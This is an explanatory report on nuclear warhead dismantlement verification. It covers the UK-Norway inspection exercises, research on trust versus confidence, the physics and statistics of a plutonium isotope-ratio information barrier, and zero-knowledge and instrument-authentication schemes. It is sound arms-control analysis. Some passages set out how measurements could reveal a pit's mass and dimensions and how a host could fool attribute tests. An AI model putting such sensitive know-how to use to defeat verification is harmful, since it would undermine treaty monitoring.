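The Norwegian site was not high-security, and the partners thought their exercise there had treated security and safety too lightly. For the next exercise, AWE's security and facility staff set up a building to resemble part of a weapons complex. AWE and Ministry of Defence staff played the hosts, and Norwegians played the inspectors. Some of the Norwegians had worked as inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention or in nuclear safeguards, and others had played hosts in the earlier exercises.

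The planners also changed the hosts' instructions. In Norway, both sides had been instructed to cooperate. This time, as the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* explains, the planners told the hosts to put security first, act as if they had little experience of inspections, and respond to requests without volunteering anything. The planners accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied.

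The first day was for negotiation. The Norwegians arrived with draft procedures and expected a full briefing. They asked for details of how the host moved weapons around the site. They also asked for drawings of the building so they could look for routes someone might use to remove nuclear material. They wanted to confirm the location by GPS and to see all ten of the bombs due for dismantlement. They asked about the size and construction of the container because its walls would affect a radiation reading.

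The hosts refused to provide the drawings, the GPS position or anything about transport. They would not describe how the container was made, because they considered it part of the weapon's physical protection. They worried that background radiation readings might reveal what went on in the building, and suggested leaving the matter to joint work on the instrument.

The two sides also misunderstood each other's words. The documents referred to a "storage/receipt facility", meaning an area set aside for inspections, to which the host would bring one bomb in its container. The Norwegians thought it was the place where the host kept its weapons, but the host would not reveal that location. The planners had reused documents from 2008 and 2009 that had never properly defined what the facility was for.

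The hosts allowed four inspectors in at a time, for no more than 75 minutes, citing explosive and radiation safety. They also had a security motive, since a short visit by a small group is easier to control. The Norwegians thought the 75 minutes applied to the room with the container, but the British meant the whole building, including the area where everyone changed into protective clothing. Changing used up a good part of the visit.

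On the second day the inspectors went in as two groups. The security measures surprised them because the hosts had mentioned only some the day before. Inside, they had to stay on marked walkways and away from the walls. Only one inspector, who checked the seals, could approach the container. While one group was inside, the other waited in a different building, which made it hard for the team to coordinate.

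A trial of the seals went somewhat better. The host offered a selection of seals and the inspectors chose two sets at random. They took one set away to pull apart and examine. The host carried the other set in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in view until it reached the container. Finding nothing wrong with the first set would give the inspectors some reason to trust the second. But both sides lost sight of the bag at times on the way in, and a dishonest host could have used those moments to switch the seals.

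The inspectors left without a suitable plan for monitoring the dismantlement, which was one of the main things they had come for. They could not say whether the building had another exit. Without knowing how the container was made, they could not tell whether a seal on it would be useful or how well a radiation detector would work through its walls. They also knew too little about the room to rule out the host faking a measurement there.

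The participants have described this result in different ways. Høibråten, who works for Norway's defence research institute, told a conference in May 2011 that foreign inspectors should be able to enter a high-security site. In its account of the exercise, the UK-Norway Initiative said the inspectors achieved their objectives, but with low confidence in what they had learned. In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom wrote more bluntly that the inspectors had an incomplete picture of the building and had not developed a suitable strategy. The 2015 judgement is the most useful for anyone drafting a treaty, because inspectors who gain access to a site must also be able to check something there.

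The reason the visit failed is less clear. The partners concluded that a cooperative host increases inspectors' confidence. But between 2009 and 2010 they had changed the site, the level of security and the hosts' instructions, and had swapped the two countries' roles. They had also compared a week of monitoring with a short first visit. The inspectors' unhappiness was predictable, because the partners had told the hosts to be unhelpful. The confusion over the word "facility" and the inspectors' losing sight of the seals are better evidence, since neither was part of the hosts' instructions.

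The NPT cannot explain all of the friction either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a similar quarrel between two nuclear-armed allies in the large US–UK exercise of 2010 and 2011. The monitoring team did not expect to have to explain why it accepted or rejected a piece of equipment. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a botched check could lead to them being falsely accused of a treaty violation. The monitors found the hosts' questions controlling and brushed them aside, and the hosts began to doubt the monitors' sincerity.

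### Trust and confidence

After three exercises, the partners had reported both high and low confidence without defining the term, and they could not say how to measure it or how much a treaty would need. Researchers at King's College London joined the work to study these questions and began by distinguishing confidence from trust. They defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, or what you know to be true, and trust as what you believe to be true because you expect the other side to have good intentions.

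Norway and the United Kingdom argue that verification has to produce high confidence regardless of how much the two sides trust each other. A government that trusts its partner completely may have no way of noticing if the partner starts to cheat, while one that distrusts its partner may still be sure that it would catch any cheating.

On these definitions, the British inspectors' "high confidence" in 2009 was probably a mixture of confidence and trust. Their seals and measurements were evidence, but the hosts' exemplary cooperation, which they also cited, was mainly a reason for trust. Relations between the teams had also become friendlier over the week. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge that people who get to know each other may mistake trust for confidence. They also think familiarity is useful, because inspectors who know a site's routine are more likely to notice when something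 is out of place.

### The student exercises

The UK–Norway Initiative and King's College began running student exercises in Norway in 2013 to study trust more systematically. Six had taken place by April 2015, with students from universities in Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, counted eight by November 2016.

The organisers tried to avoid the confusion of 2010. Students attended lectures and a briefing, and received background documents that set out the treaty's aims, the inspection procedures and each side's rights. With the rules clear, the researchers could vary the technical information students received and the human factors likely to affect their trust, and see how each influenced their assessment of the inspection. They collected the students' views through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and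 feedback during play, and observed their behaviour.

In one of the scenarios described in *Seminar on disarmament in Oslo* (Sahling, 2014), an emergency had knocked out the surveillance cameras in a building that held nuclear weapon components. The students had to establish that nothing illegal had happened during the blackout and that every component was where it should be. They made physical checks, but also had to negotiate for access with the site's operators, played by British and Norwegian experts, and piece together the events from what the operators told them. A Scotland Yard detective and a former United Nations weapons inspector who had worked in Iraq lectured on method.

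This problem was a good choice for studying trust because, after the cameras stop recording, inspectors can check what is in the building now but have to decide whether to believe part of the host's account of what happened.

Allen, Bowen and colleagues drew on six of the simulations in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2016). They argue that secrecy will probably make complete confidence in a dismantlement impossible, or at best very hard to reach, so the role of trust needs study in its own right. The fullest account of the project is the book *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, by Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues. In a review, Brunts (2020) found that the simulations gave substantial insight into human influences on verification. Brunts adds that the gap between what inspectors can observe and what they must accept may matter much more in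 a real inspection, and that negotiators who ignore it could easily undermine the disarmament process.

However, the data were qualitative and came from only six simulations with students. They can show how trust enters into an inspector's reasoning, but not how often it would mislead professional inspectors. The researchers were also close to the programme they were studying. Keir Allen worked at AWE and Ole Reistad at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology. Hassan Elbahtimy had attended the 2008 and 2009 exercises as a VERTIC observer, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *King's College London*.

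### How far the exercises support the rules

By 2015 the partners had drawn up a set of rules. The two sides should agree on procedures, rights and definitions before an inspection, so that inspectors do not have to negotiate serious matters on arrival. They should hold several preparatory visits and avoid improvised ones, because a host that is unsure what to expect will restrict everything. A host can draft a general plan for managed access on its own, but needs its treaty partner's agreement to finish the details. It may then have to change how the site works, and getting approval from its own safety and security regulators could take a long time. The plan must also cover equipment from when it arrives until it leaves.

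There is a strong case for agreeing on definitions and procedures in advance, because vague documents caused trouble with both a helpful host in Norway and an unhelpful one in Britain. But the 2009 visit shows that a written agreement is not enough. The teams had agreed that Norwegian staff would take the measurements, and then did the opposite. Cliff and colleagues suggest that hosts rehearse among themselves before inspectors arrive, which would help with this kind of mistake.

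There is less evidence against improvised visits. The partners never compared an improvised visit with a carefully planned one with all else equal, and the host in 2010 had been told to be difficult. The rule against improvising is plausible, but it rests more on the participants' judgement than on anything the exercises measured.

The safety findings are more solid. AWE runs real explosives buildings, and its staff based the mock facility on controls like those they might use at a weapons site. A limit of four inspectors would slow a real team for the same reasons it slowed the Norwegians. Norway and the United Kingdom say governments without nuclear weapons can prepare for such limits by asking the people who run their own explosives and nuclear plants.

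A purpose-built dismantlement plant would avoid some of these problems. Cliff and colleagues favour the idea because inspectors could compare the finished building with agreed drawings and look for hidden spaces before any warhead arrived. The 2010 inspectors had lacked this information. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The UK* records that when the partners asked officials from other countries about the idea in December 2011, the officials thought the cost was very likely to be prohibitive.

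The same officials found the scenario realistic compared with inspections they knew, but warned that a real inspection might be more hostile. They also thought that other cultures and personalities could produce different results. Everyone in the exercises came from two friendly countries, and the Norwegians spoke excellent English, so the exercises' failures are more informative than their successes. For example, the participants could not agree on the meaning of "facility", and negotiators working through interpreters will probably find it harder.

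Nobody cheated in the exercises, so they cannot show whether glitter seals and radiation sweeps would stop a host determined to cheat. They also did not establish how much access is enough. Cliff and colleagues write that no exercise up to 2010 had tried to find the point at which the information inspectors need matches what a host is willing to give. Researchers at King's College and AWE have since turned to game-like simulations of treaty verification. In *Gameful Simulations for Exploring Nuclear Arms Control Treaty Verification as a Systems Problem*, McNeill, Borgo and colleagues (2024) assume that even a state that intends to comply will want to disclose as little as possible.

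Norway and the United Kingdom conclude that a host can admit foreign inspectors to sensitive nuclear weapon facilities without compromising its security or breaking the NPT. The exercises support this conclusion for guards, searches and escorts. They are much weaker evidence that a host can protect a warhead's design, because they involved no real design secrets.

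## Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

Inspectors who have reached a sealed container still have to find out what is in it. The British–Norwegian information barrier checks whether the container holds plutonium and whether that plutonium is above an agreed grade. It shows a green light if both are true and a red light otherwise. Inspectors see nothing else, so they need to know how often the light is wrong and what kinds of fake could turn it green.

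### From gamma rays to a green light

The instrument measures the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. A reactor makes plutonium-239 when uranium absorbs neutrons. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which weapon designers try to minimise. *Estimering av fissilt materiale i kjernevåpen basert på passive gamma- og nøytronmålinger* (Haugstad, 2012), a study for Norway's defence research institute, takes weapons-grade plutonium to be 93.3 per cent plutonium-239 and 6.0 per cent plutonium-240, a ratio of about 15.6. Plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel usually has a ratio of two or three. The Trilateral Initiative's limit, expressed as the same ratio, was at least 10.

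Both isotopes give off gamma rays at fixed energies. The detector records the energy each gamma ray deposits, and the counts at each energy form a spectrum. This is a graph with narrow peaks at the energies typical of each isotope, on top of a smooth background of scattered and stray radiation. The UK-Norway Initiative said in 2009 that it had chosen a high-resolution detector because it gives a more reliable result and is harder to fool. The detector also has to separate peaks that lie close together. Haugstad suggests using a plutonium-240 peak at 642 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy) and a plutonium-239 peak at 652 keV, which differ by only about 1.5 per cent.

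Software then looks for the peaks. Chambers (2020), in *Technical Challenges in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, marks two regions of the spectrum, one from 350 to 450 keV for plutonium in general and one around 600 keV for the two isotopes. For each line, the software fits a curve to the peak and subtracts the background beneath it. The remaining area is the number of gamma rays counted from that isotope. Americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages, also has lines close to both regions, so the software has to divide the counts among overlapping peaks.

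The two areas do not give the ratio directly. Plutonium-240 decays nearly four times as fast as plutonium-239, and each decay is about twice as likely to produce the gamma ray in question. Gram for gram, it therefore produces about seven times as many. If N stands for the number of counts in a peak and M for the mass of an isotope, then roughly

M(239) / M(240) = 7 × N(239) / N(240)

For Haugstad's weapons-grade mixture, the plutonium-239 peak would be a little over twice the size of the other.

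This formula has no term for the shape of the plutonium or the thickness of the container. Gamma rays at 642 and 652 keV are lost in almost the same proportion on the way out, so the losses cancel. According to Haugstad, the result therefore hardly depends on the warhead's geometry, which helps inspectors who may not know it. Lines further apart in energy would need a correction, because higher-energy gamma rays escape from deeper in the metal.

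Finally, the software compares the ratio with the agreed threshold and switches on one of the lights.

### What the raw spectrum would give away

The spectrum has to stay hidden because someone with a calculator could work backwards from it. Haugstad goes through the steps for a pit that the host has removed from the warhead, assuming that the plutonium forms a hollow sphere. Plutonium absorbs its own gamma rays so strongly that, at 375 keV, only about the outermost two millimetres contribute to what a detector sees. For a detector some distance away, the volume that contributes is

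V = π × R² × δ

where R is the sphere's outer radius and δ is the depth from which gamma rays escape. Anyone who knows how far away the detector is, how efficient it is and how strongly plutonium emits at that energy can count the gamma rays and solve for R.

A neutron count can reveal the pit's mass because neutrons escape from all parts of the metal and nearly all of them come from plutonium-240. By Haugstad's figures, a kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium emits about 56,000 neutrons a second, about 55,000 of them from that isotope. The count gives the mass of plutonium-240, and the isotope ratio converts this into the mass of plutonium-239. The total mass and the outer radius then give the thickness of the shell. One gamma-ray detector and one neutron counter would therefore be enough to find the pit's composition, mass and dimensions.

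The British–Norwegian information barrier has no neutron counter, but its gamma-ray spectrum would still reveal the plutonium's isotopic make-up and, for a bare pit, allow an estimate of the radius. The precise make-up can also indicate which reactor produced the plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom say they test only whether the isotopic ratio exceeds a threshold because the composition may be secret.

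The threshold also needs protection. Inspectors learn very little from a pass at 10, but if they could reset the threshold and measure again, they could find the true ratio by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Four measurements would narrow a range of 10 to 26 to a band one unit wide. A treaty would therefore have to fix the threshold in advance and prevent inspectors from changing it.

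The calculation for the bare pit does not work for an assembled warhead, because the surrounding layers absorb most of the gamma rays. Haugstad estimates that at 375 keV a weapon like the Nagasaki bomb would weaken the signal by a factor of 10¹⁷. Even an ideal detector would take around 100,000 hours to register a single gamma ray, before allowing for absorption in the plutonium itself. In a more modern design, the signal would fall by a factor of about 10¹⁰ with a layer of depleted uranium around the plutonium, or 10⁵ with a layer of tungsten. An inspector cannot correct for these layers without knowing what they are, which the host will not disclose. Haugstad concludes that estimating mass from gamma rays is realistic only for the bare pit.

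The ratio is less sensitive to this problem because both lines weaken together, but enough gamma rays still have to escape. The 1989 measurement aboard the *Slava* shows that enough do for some designs. For others, inspectors might have to wait until the host has removed the pit, then rely on the chain of custody to link it to the warhead that entered the building.

### From cobalt to plutonium

The first prototypes only had to detect cobalt-60. The UK-Norway Initiative's 2009 plans allowed for adding cobalt-57 or another element later, so that the scientists could practise measuring an isotope ratio without using plutonium. During the mock dismantlement that June, the inspectors used the barrier four times and got a pass each time, according to NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012). These results showed that the equipment worked outside the laboratory, but they are poor evidence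 that it would reject the wrong object, because every container measured did hold the cobalt.

In May 2011 Høibråten reported that a plutonium version was nearly complete. In the autumn of 2012 the partners took it to Dounreay, a licensed nuclear site in the north of Scotland. They measured samples of several hundred grams each, with a range of isotope ratios, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, observed. They then modified the instrument to make its results more accurate. In 2014 they tested the improved analysis on several internationally recognised plutonium standards. Other laboratories have already established the composition of such standards, so a tester can see how far off each reading is.

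Norway and the United Kingdom used these results to estimate how often the instrument would wrongly pass or fail an object in a laboratory. Their 2015 paper gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how close to the threshold an item could be before the light became unreliable. The paper says only that the barrier can confirm weapons-grade plutonium "in a laboratory environment". The partners thought the remaining difficulty was interpreting a result from an unknown object in a working facility.

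In *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), some of whom had taken part in the project for Norway, re-examined the method using the plutonium data that the project had collected. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks, and they thought the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also studied whether other radioactive sources could spoil the result.

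Background readings can also be sensitive, as the hosts in the 2010 exercise feared. An instrument that corrects for background has to measure it, and the host may want that reading kept behind the information barrier too.

A further check used spent reactor fuel, which contains plutonium mixed with many other radioactive substances. In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) ran the British–Norwegian method and an established program, PC-FRAM, on the same data. The results agreed well, with some differences that the team attributed to the other radioactive substances and to the use of different parts of the spectrum. The agreement is encouraging because spent fuel is a much messier source than a pit. But its plutonium normally falls far below a weapons-grade threshold, so the test does not show how the method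 would perform on plutonium near that threshold.

### How often a threshold test goes wrong

Radioactive decay is random, so two measurements of the same object give slightly different ratios. The following example uses invented numbers, not the real instrument's, to show what this could mean for a treaty. Suppose the threshold is 10, every genuine item has a true ratio of 11, and readings scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6.

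A genuine item fails if its reading is more than 1 too low, which is 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations. On a bell curve this happens 4.8 per cent of the time. If inspectors test 50 genuine warheads, the chance that all of them pass is 0.952 to the power of 50, or about 9 per cent. Even with an honest host, the inspectors therefore have a 91 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

Averaging four independent measurements halves the standard deviation to 0.3, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements. This puts the threshold 3.33 standard deviations from a genuine item's ratio. A fake with a ratio of 9 passes if its reading is more than 1 too high, which is also an error of more than 3.33 standard deviations.

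| | One measurement | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine item at 11 fails | 4.8% | 0.04% |
| At least one false alarm among 50 genuine items | 91% | 2% |
| A fake at 9 passes | 4.8% | 0.04% |
| A fake at 9.9 passes | 43% | 37% |

A host that knows the threshold can choose material just below it, like the fake at 9.9, and averaging four measurements hardly improves the inspectors' chances of catching it. However, such a host gains little, since it has given up plutonium almost as good as the real thing. The fakes that matter most are far below the threshold and are easy to catch.

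A single fake at 9 has about a one in 21 chance of passing one measurement. If the host submits ten, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one passes, but almost no chance that all ten do. Inspectors are therefore much more likely to detect large-scale cheating than a single substitution. This helps only if they can tell a real failure from a false alarm, and with a 91 per cent chance of false alarms, they would not want to accuse the host because of one red light.

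The procedure for repeat measurements can also make cheating easier. If inspectors let the host measure a failed item up to three more times and accept any pass, the fake at 9 gets through 18 per cent of the time, compared with 0.04 per cent if they average all four readings.

Inspectors cannot average the ratios themselves, because they never see them. If they took three measurements and accepted the result shown by the majority of the lights, the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 genuine items would still be about 28 per cent. The instrument has to average the ratios behind the barrier before comparing the result with the threshold, or count for four times as long.

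All of this assumes that errors are random and independent. An error that affects every reading in the same way, such as a badly subtracted background, does not average out. If it lowered every reading by 0.5, a genuine item would again fail 4.8 per cent of the time after four measurements. The problems that Reistad and colleagues raised with peak fitting and background are therefore more serious than random noise, because longer measurements would not fix them.

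Real warheads could pass the test more reliably than the item in this example. If the scatter were still 0.6, an item with the same ratio as Haugstad's mixture, 15.6, would be more than nine standard deviations above the threshold and would almost never fail. The parties could get a wide margin like this by setting the threshold well below the true ratio, as long as it stayed well above the ratio of any plutonium they wanted to exclude. But the inspectors would have to take the host's word that the gap was wide enough.

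### What a pass leaves open

The ratio does not depend on quantity either. A few grams of weapons-grade plutonium have the same ratio as a pit and would pass if measured for long enough, so a host could hand over a small piece and keep the pit.

The gamma rays also escape only from near the surface, from a depth of about two millimetres at 375 keV and five millimetres at 718 keV, so a thick enough outer layer of weapons-grade plutonium could hide lower-grade material behind it. A host could also place other radioactive sources in the container to distort the peaks, or add shielding to weaken them. Shielding is more likely to produce a fail or no result than a false pass, but a host could blame it for a failure that the host did not want to explain.

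NORSAR concedes in its account of the project that this kind of instrument can confirm that an object is consistent with a nuclear weapon but cannot positively identify it as one. The obvious remedy is to test more attributes. In a specification from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, MacArthur (2001) used a gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter to check the Trilateral Initiative's three attributes and a fourth, whether the plutonium was metallic. The mass test would exclude the scrap, and the metal test would exclude a canister of plutonium oxide from a civil store.

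The neutron counter measures mass by counting neutrons that arrive almost together. A nucleus that splits releases several at once, whereas neutrons from most other sources arrive singly. In *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System Task 1-2 Report* (2017), Kerr, Decman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore describe an American system that uses this effect to estimate the mass of plutonium-240 and compare it with a threshold. The laboratory developed the system for the US–UK exercise of 2011 and tested it extensively in 2013 and 2014. After a single command, it automatically took the measurement, analysed the data and displayed the result. Calculating the total mass of plutonium from the plutonium-240 mass still requires the isotope ratio.

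Mass estimates also have weaknesses, because inspectors do not know how the material is arranged. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2017), a survey of methods for plutonium and uranium, centres on this problem. The US–UK tests of 2013 and 2014 had already encountered it.

A host could exploit this ignorance. Haugstad notes that a thin piece of plutonium with the same visible area as a pit would produce the same gamma-ray signal at a distance. A small source of californium-252 could supply the missing neutrons. To detect the thin piece, Haugstad proposes measuring either from two or three directions, since a flat object looks different from the side, or at two well-separated energies, since a radius calculated from the wrong shape would differ between them. Either method would make cheating harder, but both require the instrument to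 collect more information about the pit's shape, which is the information the host most wants to protect. The barrier would therefore have to be more trustworthy than one that measures only a ratio.

AWE pointed out in its original study that measurements on a warhead cannot show that it came from the stockpile the host had promised to reduce. A host could submit an old, undeclared warhead and keep the one it had promised to destroy. To rule this out, inspectors would need other evidence, such as records, serial numbers and an earlier count of the host's weapons.

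The British–Norwegian information barrier would show a red light for a genuine weapon whose only fissile material was uranium. Highly enriched uranium is much harder to detect than plutonium because it emits very few neutrons on its own and its main emission is a low-energy gamma ray that is easy to shield. Inspectors would probably have to fire neutrons or gamma rays into the object and measure what came back. The Norwegian study group had hoped to avoid equipment of this kind, and hosts worry about the safety of using it near high explosives.

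Official secrecy also affected the choice of threshold for uranium. In the United States, Eckroade's *Declassification Determination* approved a detection threshold of 500 grams of uranium-235 for research on verifying warhead components. According to the notice, measurements of actual weapon components remained classified, so researchers can design and discuss a 500-gram test openly but cannot publish how it performs on those components.

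### Attributes and templates

Most of these fakes work because an attribute test checks only a few properties and passes any object that has them. A template covers much more of the object's radiation, so the scrap, the thin piece of metal and the layered fake would have to reproduce the reference spectrum as well as the ratio. Templates could also distinguish one type of warhead from another, as Britain's sensors had done by 2005. This matters if a treaty limits particular types.

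Comparing a warhead with a template does not require a high-resolution detector. A cheaper, low-resolution detector blurs neighbouring lines into broad humps, which makes isotope ratios hard to calculate, but a computer can still check whether two spectra have the same overall shape. *Low-resolution gamma-ray spectrometry for an information barrier* takes this approach and compares the spectra by several criteria. The blurring also improves security, because a failure of the barrier would reveal less detail.

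The comparison still needs a tolerance, so it has the same statistical problem as the ratio test. Two warheads of the same type are not exactly alike, because their plutonium may come from different batches and its americium content changes with age. The tolerance has to be loose enough to pass genuine old warheads but tight enough to reject good fakes.

The reference warhead causes more trouble. If the host supplies a decoy as the reference for a template, every identical decoy will pass and every real warhead will fail, and a more accurate instrument will make this worse. An attribute test needs no reference, so inspectors can use it on the first object they see. It seems sensible to make the reference pass an attribute test first, although this excludes only the cruder decoys.

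The host has its own reason to object to templates, because the stored measurement is a detailed record of a secret object and both sides have to preserve that record for as long as the treaty lasts. Anderson and colleagues describe two-lock storage that protects against theft by either side, but a copy of the secret would still exist.

### Comparing warheads without recording them

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording their secret design information. Their paper, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, adapts a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

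An example with marbles illustrates the idea. A host wants to prove that two cups contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. The host secretly prepares two buckets, each holding 100 marbles minus the number in a cup. The inspector decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both. Two totals of 100 indicate that the cups matched, without revealing how many marbles they held. A host with unequal cups could prepare unequal buckets to compensate, but would have to guess which cup the inspector would pair with which bucket, and would guess wrong half the time. After five rounds, the chance of cheating undetected is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

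For warheads, the host puts an item between a source of high-energy neutrons and an array of detectors. Dense or thick parts let fewer neutrons through, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. But the host has secretly loaded each detector with a starting count, high where the warhead blocks many neutrons and low where it blocks few. If the item matches the reference, the starting and measured counts add up to the same total in every detector, and the inspectors see a blank picture. The inspectors choose at random which set of loaded detectors to use with the reference and which with the item under test.

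The random scatter in the counts could still reveal information about the warhead. A count with an expected total of 5,000 typically varies by its square root, about 71. If the host loaded an exact number into each detector, only the neutrons that came through the warhead would vary, and the scatter would show how many there were. The host therefore has to load counts that vary randomly in the same way. The total then scatters like a single count of 5,000, however much of it came from the warhead.

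Glaser and colleagues proposed detectors that contain tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron that hits a droplet turns it into a bubble, and the inspectors count the bubbles afterwards. The detectors have no electronics, and so no software in which either side could hide something.

The 2014 paper tested the method in computer simulations. *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2016), by Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, reports an experiment with real neutrons and bubble detectors. They could tell matching arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes from different ones without revealing the pattern, which established that the preloading works physically. The cubes contained no fissile material, though, and a real warhead would complicate the measurement by emitting its own neutrons and producing more when the beam struck it.

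High-energy neutrons reveal shapes and densities well but distinguish isotopes poorly. A host might be able to replace weapons-grade plutonium with a lower grade of the same shape and leave the image nearly unchanged. In *Physical Cryptographic Verification of Nuclear Warheads* (2016), R. Scott Kemp and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested using a gamma-ray beam instead. Each isotope absorbs gamma rays at a few exact energies and re-emits them, so a beam that has passed through a warhead is weaker at the energies of the isotopes inside. The remaining beam hits a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host, and inspectors measure the gamma rays that the foil sends back. Because this signal depends on both the warhead and the foil, the inspectors cannot work out what either contains, but they can check that the reference and the test item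 produce the same signal with the same foil.

Jayson Vavrek and colleagues tested a technique based on nuclear resonance fluorescence in *Experimental Demonstration of an Isotope-Sensitive Warhead Verification Technique Using Nuclear Resonance Fluorescence* (2018). They used depleted uranium in place of weapon material and detected hoaxes in which lead replaced the uranium. In *A Physically Cryptographic Warhead Verification System Using Neutron Induced Nuclear Resonances* (2019), Ezra Engel and Areg Danagoulian demonstrated a related method that uses slow neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at characteristic energies. Their test objects contained molybdenum and tungsten.

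None of these experiments used plutonium or a complete warhead. They show that a measurement can depend on an object's composition and structure without revealing them, which was far from obvious before 2014. A working system would need to do the same with explosives present, in a room the host controls, and with the reference and the test item in exactly the same position. A small misalignment could look like cheating, and it could also reveal a secret, because the picture is blank only when everything matches. If the host makes a mistake in loading the detectors, the inspectors may see part of the outline the host was trying to hide.

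Inspectors would also have to trust some of the hardware. They are not allowed to examine the loaded detectors or the foil before the measurement, so they depend on random choice and on the use of the same foil for both items to expose tampering. Like any template, a zero-knowledge comparison shows only that two objects are alike. One proposal is to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile that inspectors pick at random at short notice. To defeat this, a host would have to keep decoys on missiles it relies on for its defence. The inspectors would then have to follow the chosen warhead from the missile to the measuring room.

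## Building an instrument that both sides trust

Scientists could measure the ratio of plutonium isotopes long before 2007, and the British–Norwegian team could check its instrument against standard samples. But such a test only shows how the instrument works on that day, while everyone is watching. The inspectors also need to know how it will work months later in the host's building, next to a warhead, when the only output they can see is a light.

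The host fears that the instrument will leak classified information, and the inspectors fear that it will pass a fake warhead. If the host owns the weapon, builds the instrument and controls the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light", a scientist says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). Inspectors could expose such a machine with test samples that should fail, so a careful cheat would instead install a hidden switch that forces a pass only when the host wants one.

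Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, conclude that thirty years of research had not produced a workable information barrier, one that the host would be willing to use on a secret object and that would also give inspectors high confidence in the result. Inspectors might need to examine the equipment afterwards to have that confidence. They attribute the failure to distrust of the electronics, not to difficulty in detecting radiation.

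### Authentication and certification

*Certification* is the host's check that an instrument is safe and leaks no secrets. *Authentication* is the inspectors' check that it is genuine and gives true results. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes either process alone as fairly straightforward. Doing both is difficult because each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private, since whoever has it last could alter it.

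Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) that certification therefore gives the host an excellent opportunity to tamper. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days ahead. With an inspector present, the host could spend eight hours examining the equipment and partly take it apart. The host also stored it in its own building between uses. The two sides accepted this for simple neutron counters, which inspectors used mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Authentication was largely a check that the counter responded to a test source. Vavrek and colleagues expect measurements on warheads to need much stricter checks.

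The host will want complete confidence that the instrument cannot reveal secrets, while the inspectors have to accept only "appropriate" confidence in the result. MacArthur and colleagues think this is less unfair than it looks, because either side can veto the design and a host that abuses its position will soon be the inspector in the other country. The second reason does not apply to a country like Norway, which has no warheads for Britain to inspect in return.

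### Designing and choosing the equipment

Usually one side designs and builds an instrument, and the other can then check it. MacArthur and colleagues recommend that the two sides design it together, so that both know every part, and that each keep an identical reference copy. Neither side may include a "black box", a part or procedure that the other does not fully understand. The documentation should be complete enough for a third party to build another copy.

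Most of their other design rules suit both sides. The instrument should do as little as possible and consist of simple modules that people can inspect separately. It should also use common commercial parts, which can be bought anonymously so that a supplier does not know which ones to alter. A few rules matter mostly to one side. The host wants memory that holds nothing secret once the power is off, and the inspectors want cases that show whether they have been opened, since the equipment stays in the host's building.

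The two sides then make several copies of the instrument. The host certifies all of them, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and at least one other to take home. There they can take it apart with no time limit. This doesn't put the host's secrets at risk, because the copy has never been near a warhead. Any remaining copies stay under joint seal as spares.

Suppose the host supplies ten copies, and the inspectors use one and take three others apart. Assume that they always recognise an altered copy when they open it. The host succeeds if the copy in use is altered and the three opened copies are not. If it has altered two copies, there is a 2 in 10 chance that the inspectors use one of them. The other altered copy is then among the remaining nine and has a 6 in 9 chance of escaping examination. The host's chance of success is

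2/10 × 6/9 = 13%

| Copies altered, out of ten | Host uses an altered copy undetected | Inspectors open an altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 71% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

Altering two copies gives the host its best chance, but the host is then four times as likely to be caught as to succeed. Opening all nine unused copies would reduce its best chance only to 10 per cent, because the host could alter a single copy and the inspectors might pick that one. To reduce the chance further, the two sides would need more copies.

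Random selection can protect the host too. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the inspectors supply *n* copies and the host takes apart all but two, which the parties then use interchangeably. The paper puts the chance of undetected tampering at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies, but this is the chance that two altered copies both go undetected. A single altered copy would go undetected with probability 2/*n*, or 20 per cent for ten copies, so the host should rely on the lower figure only if one altered copy could do no harm.

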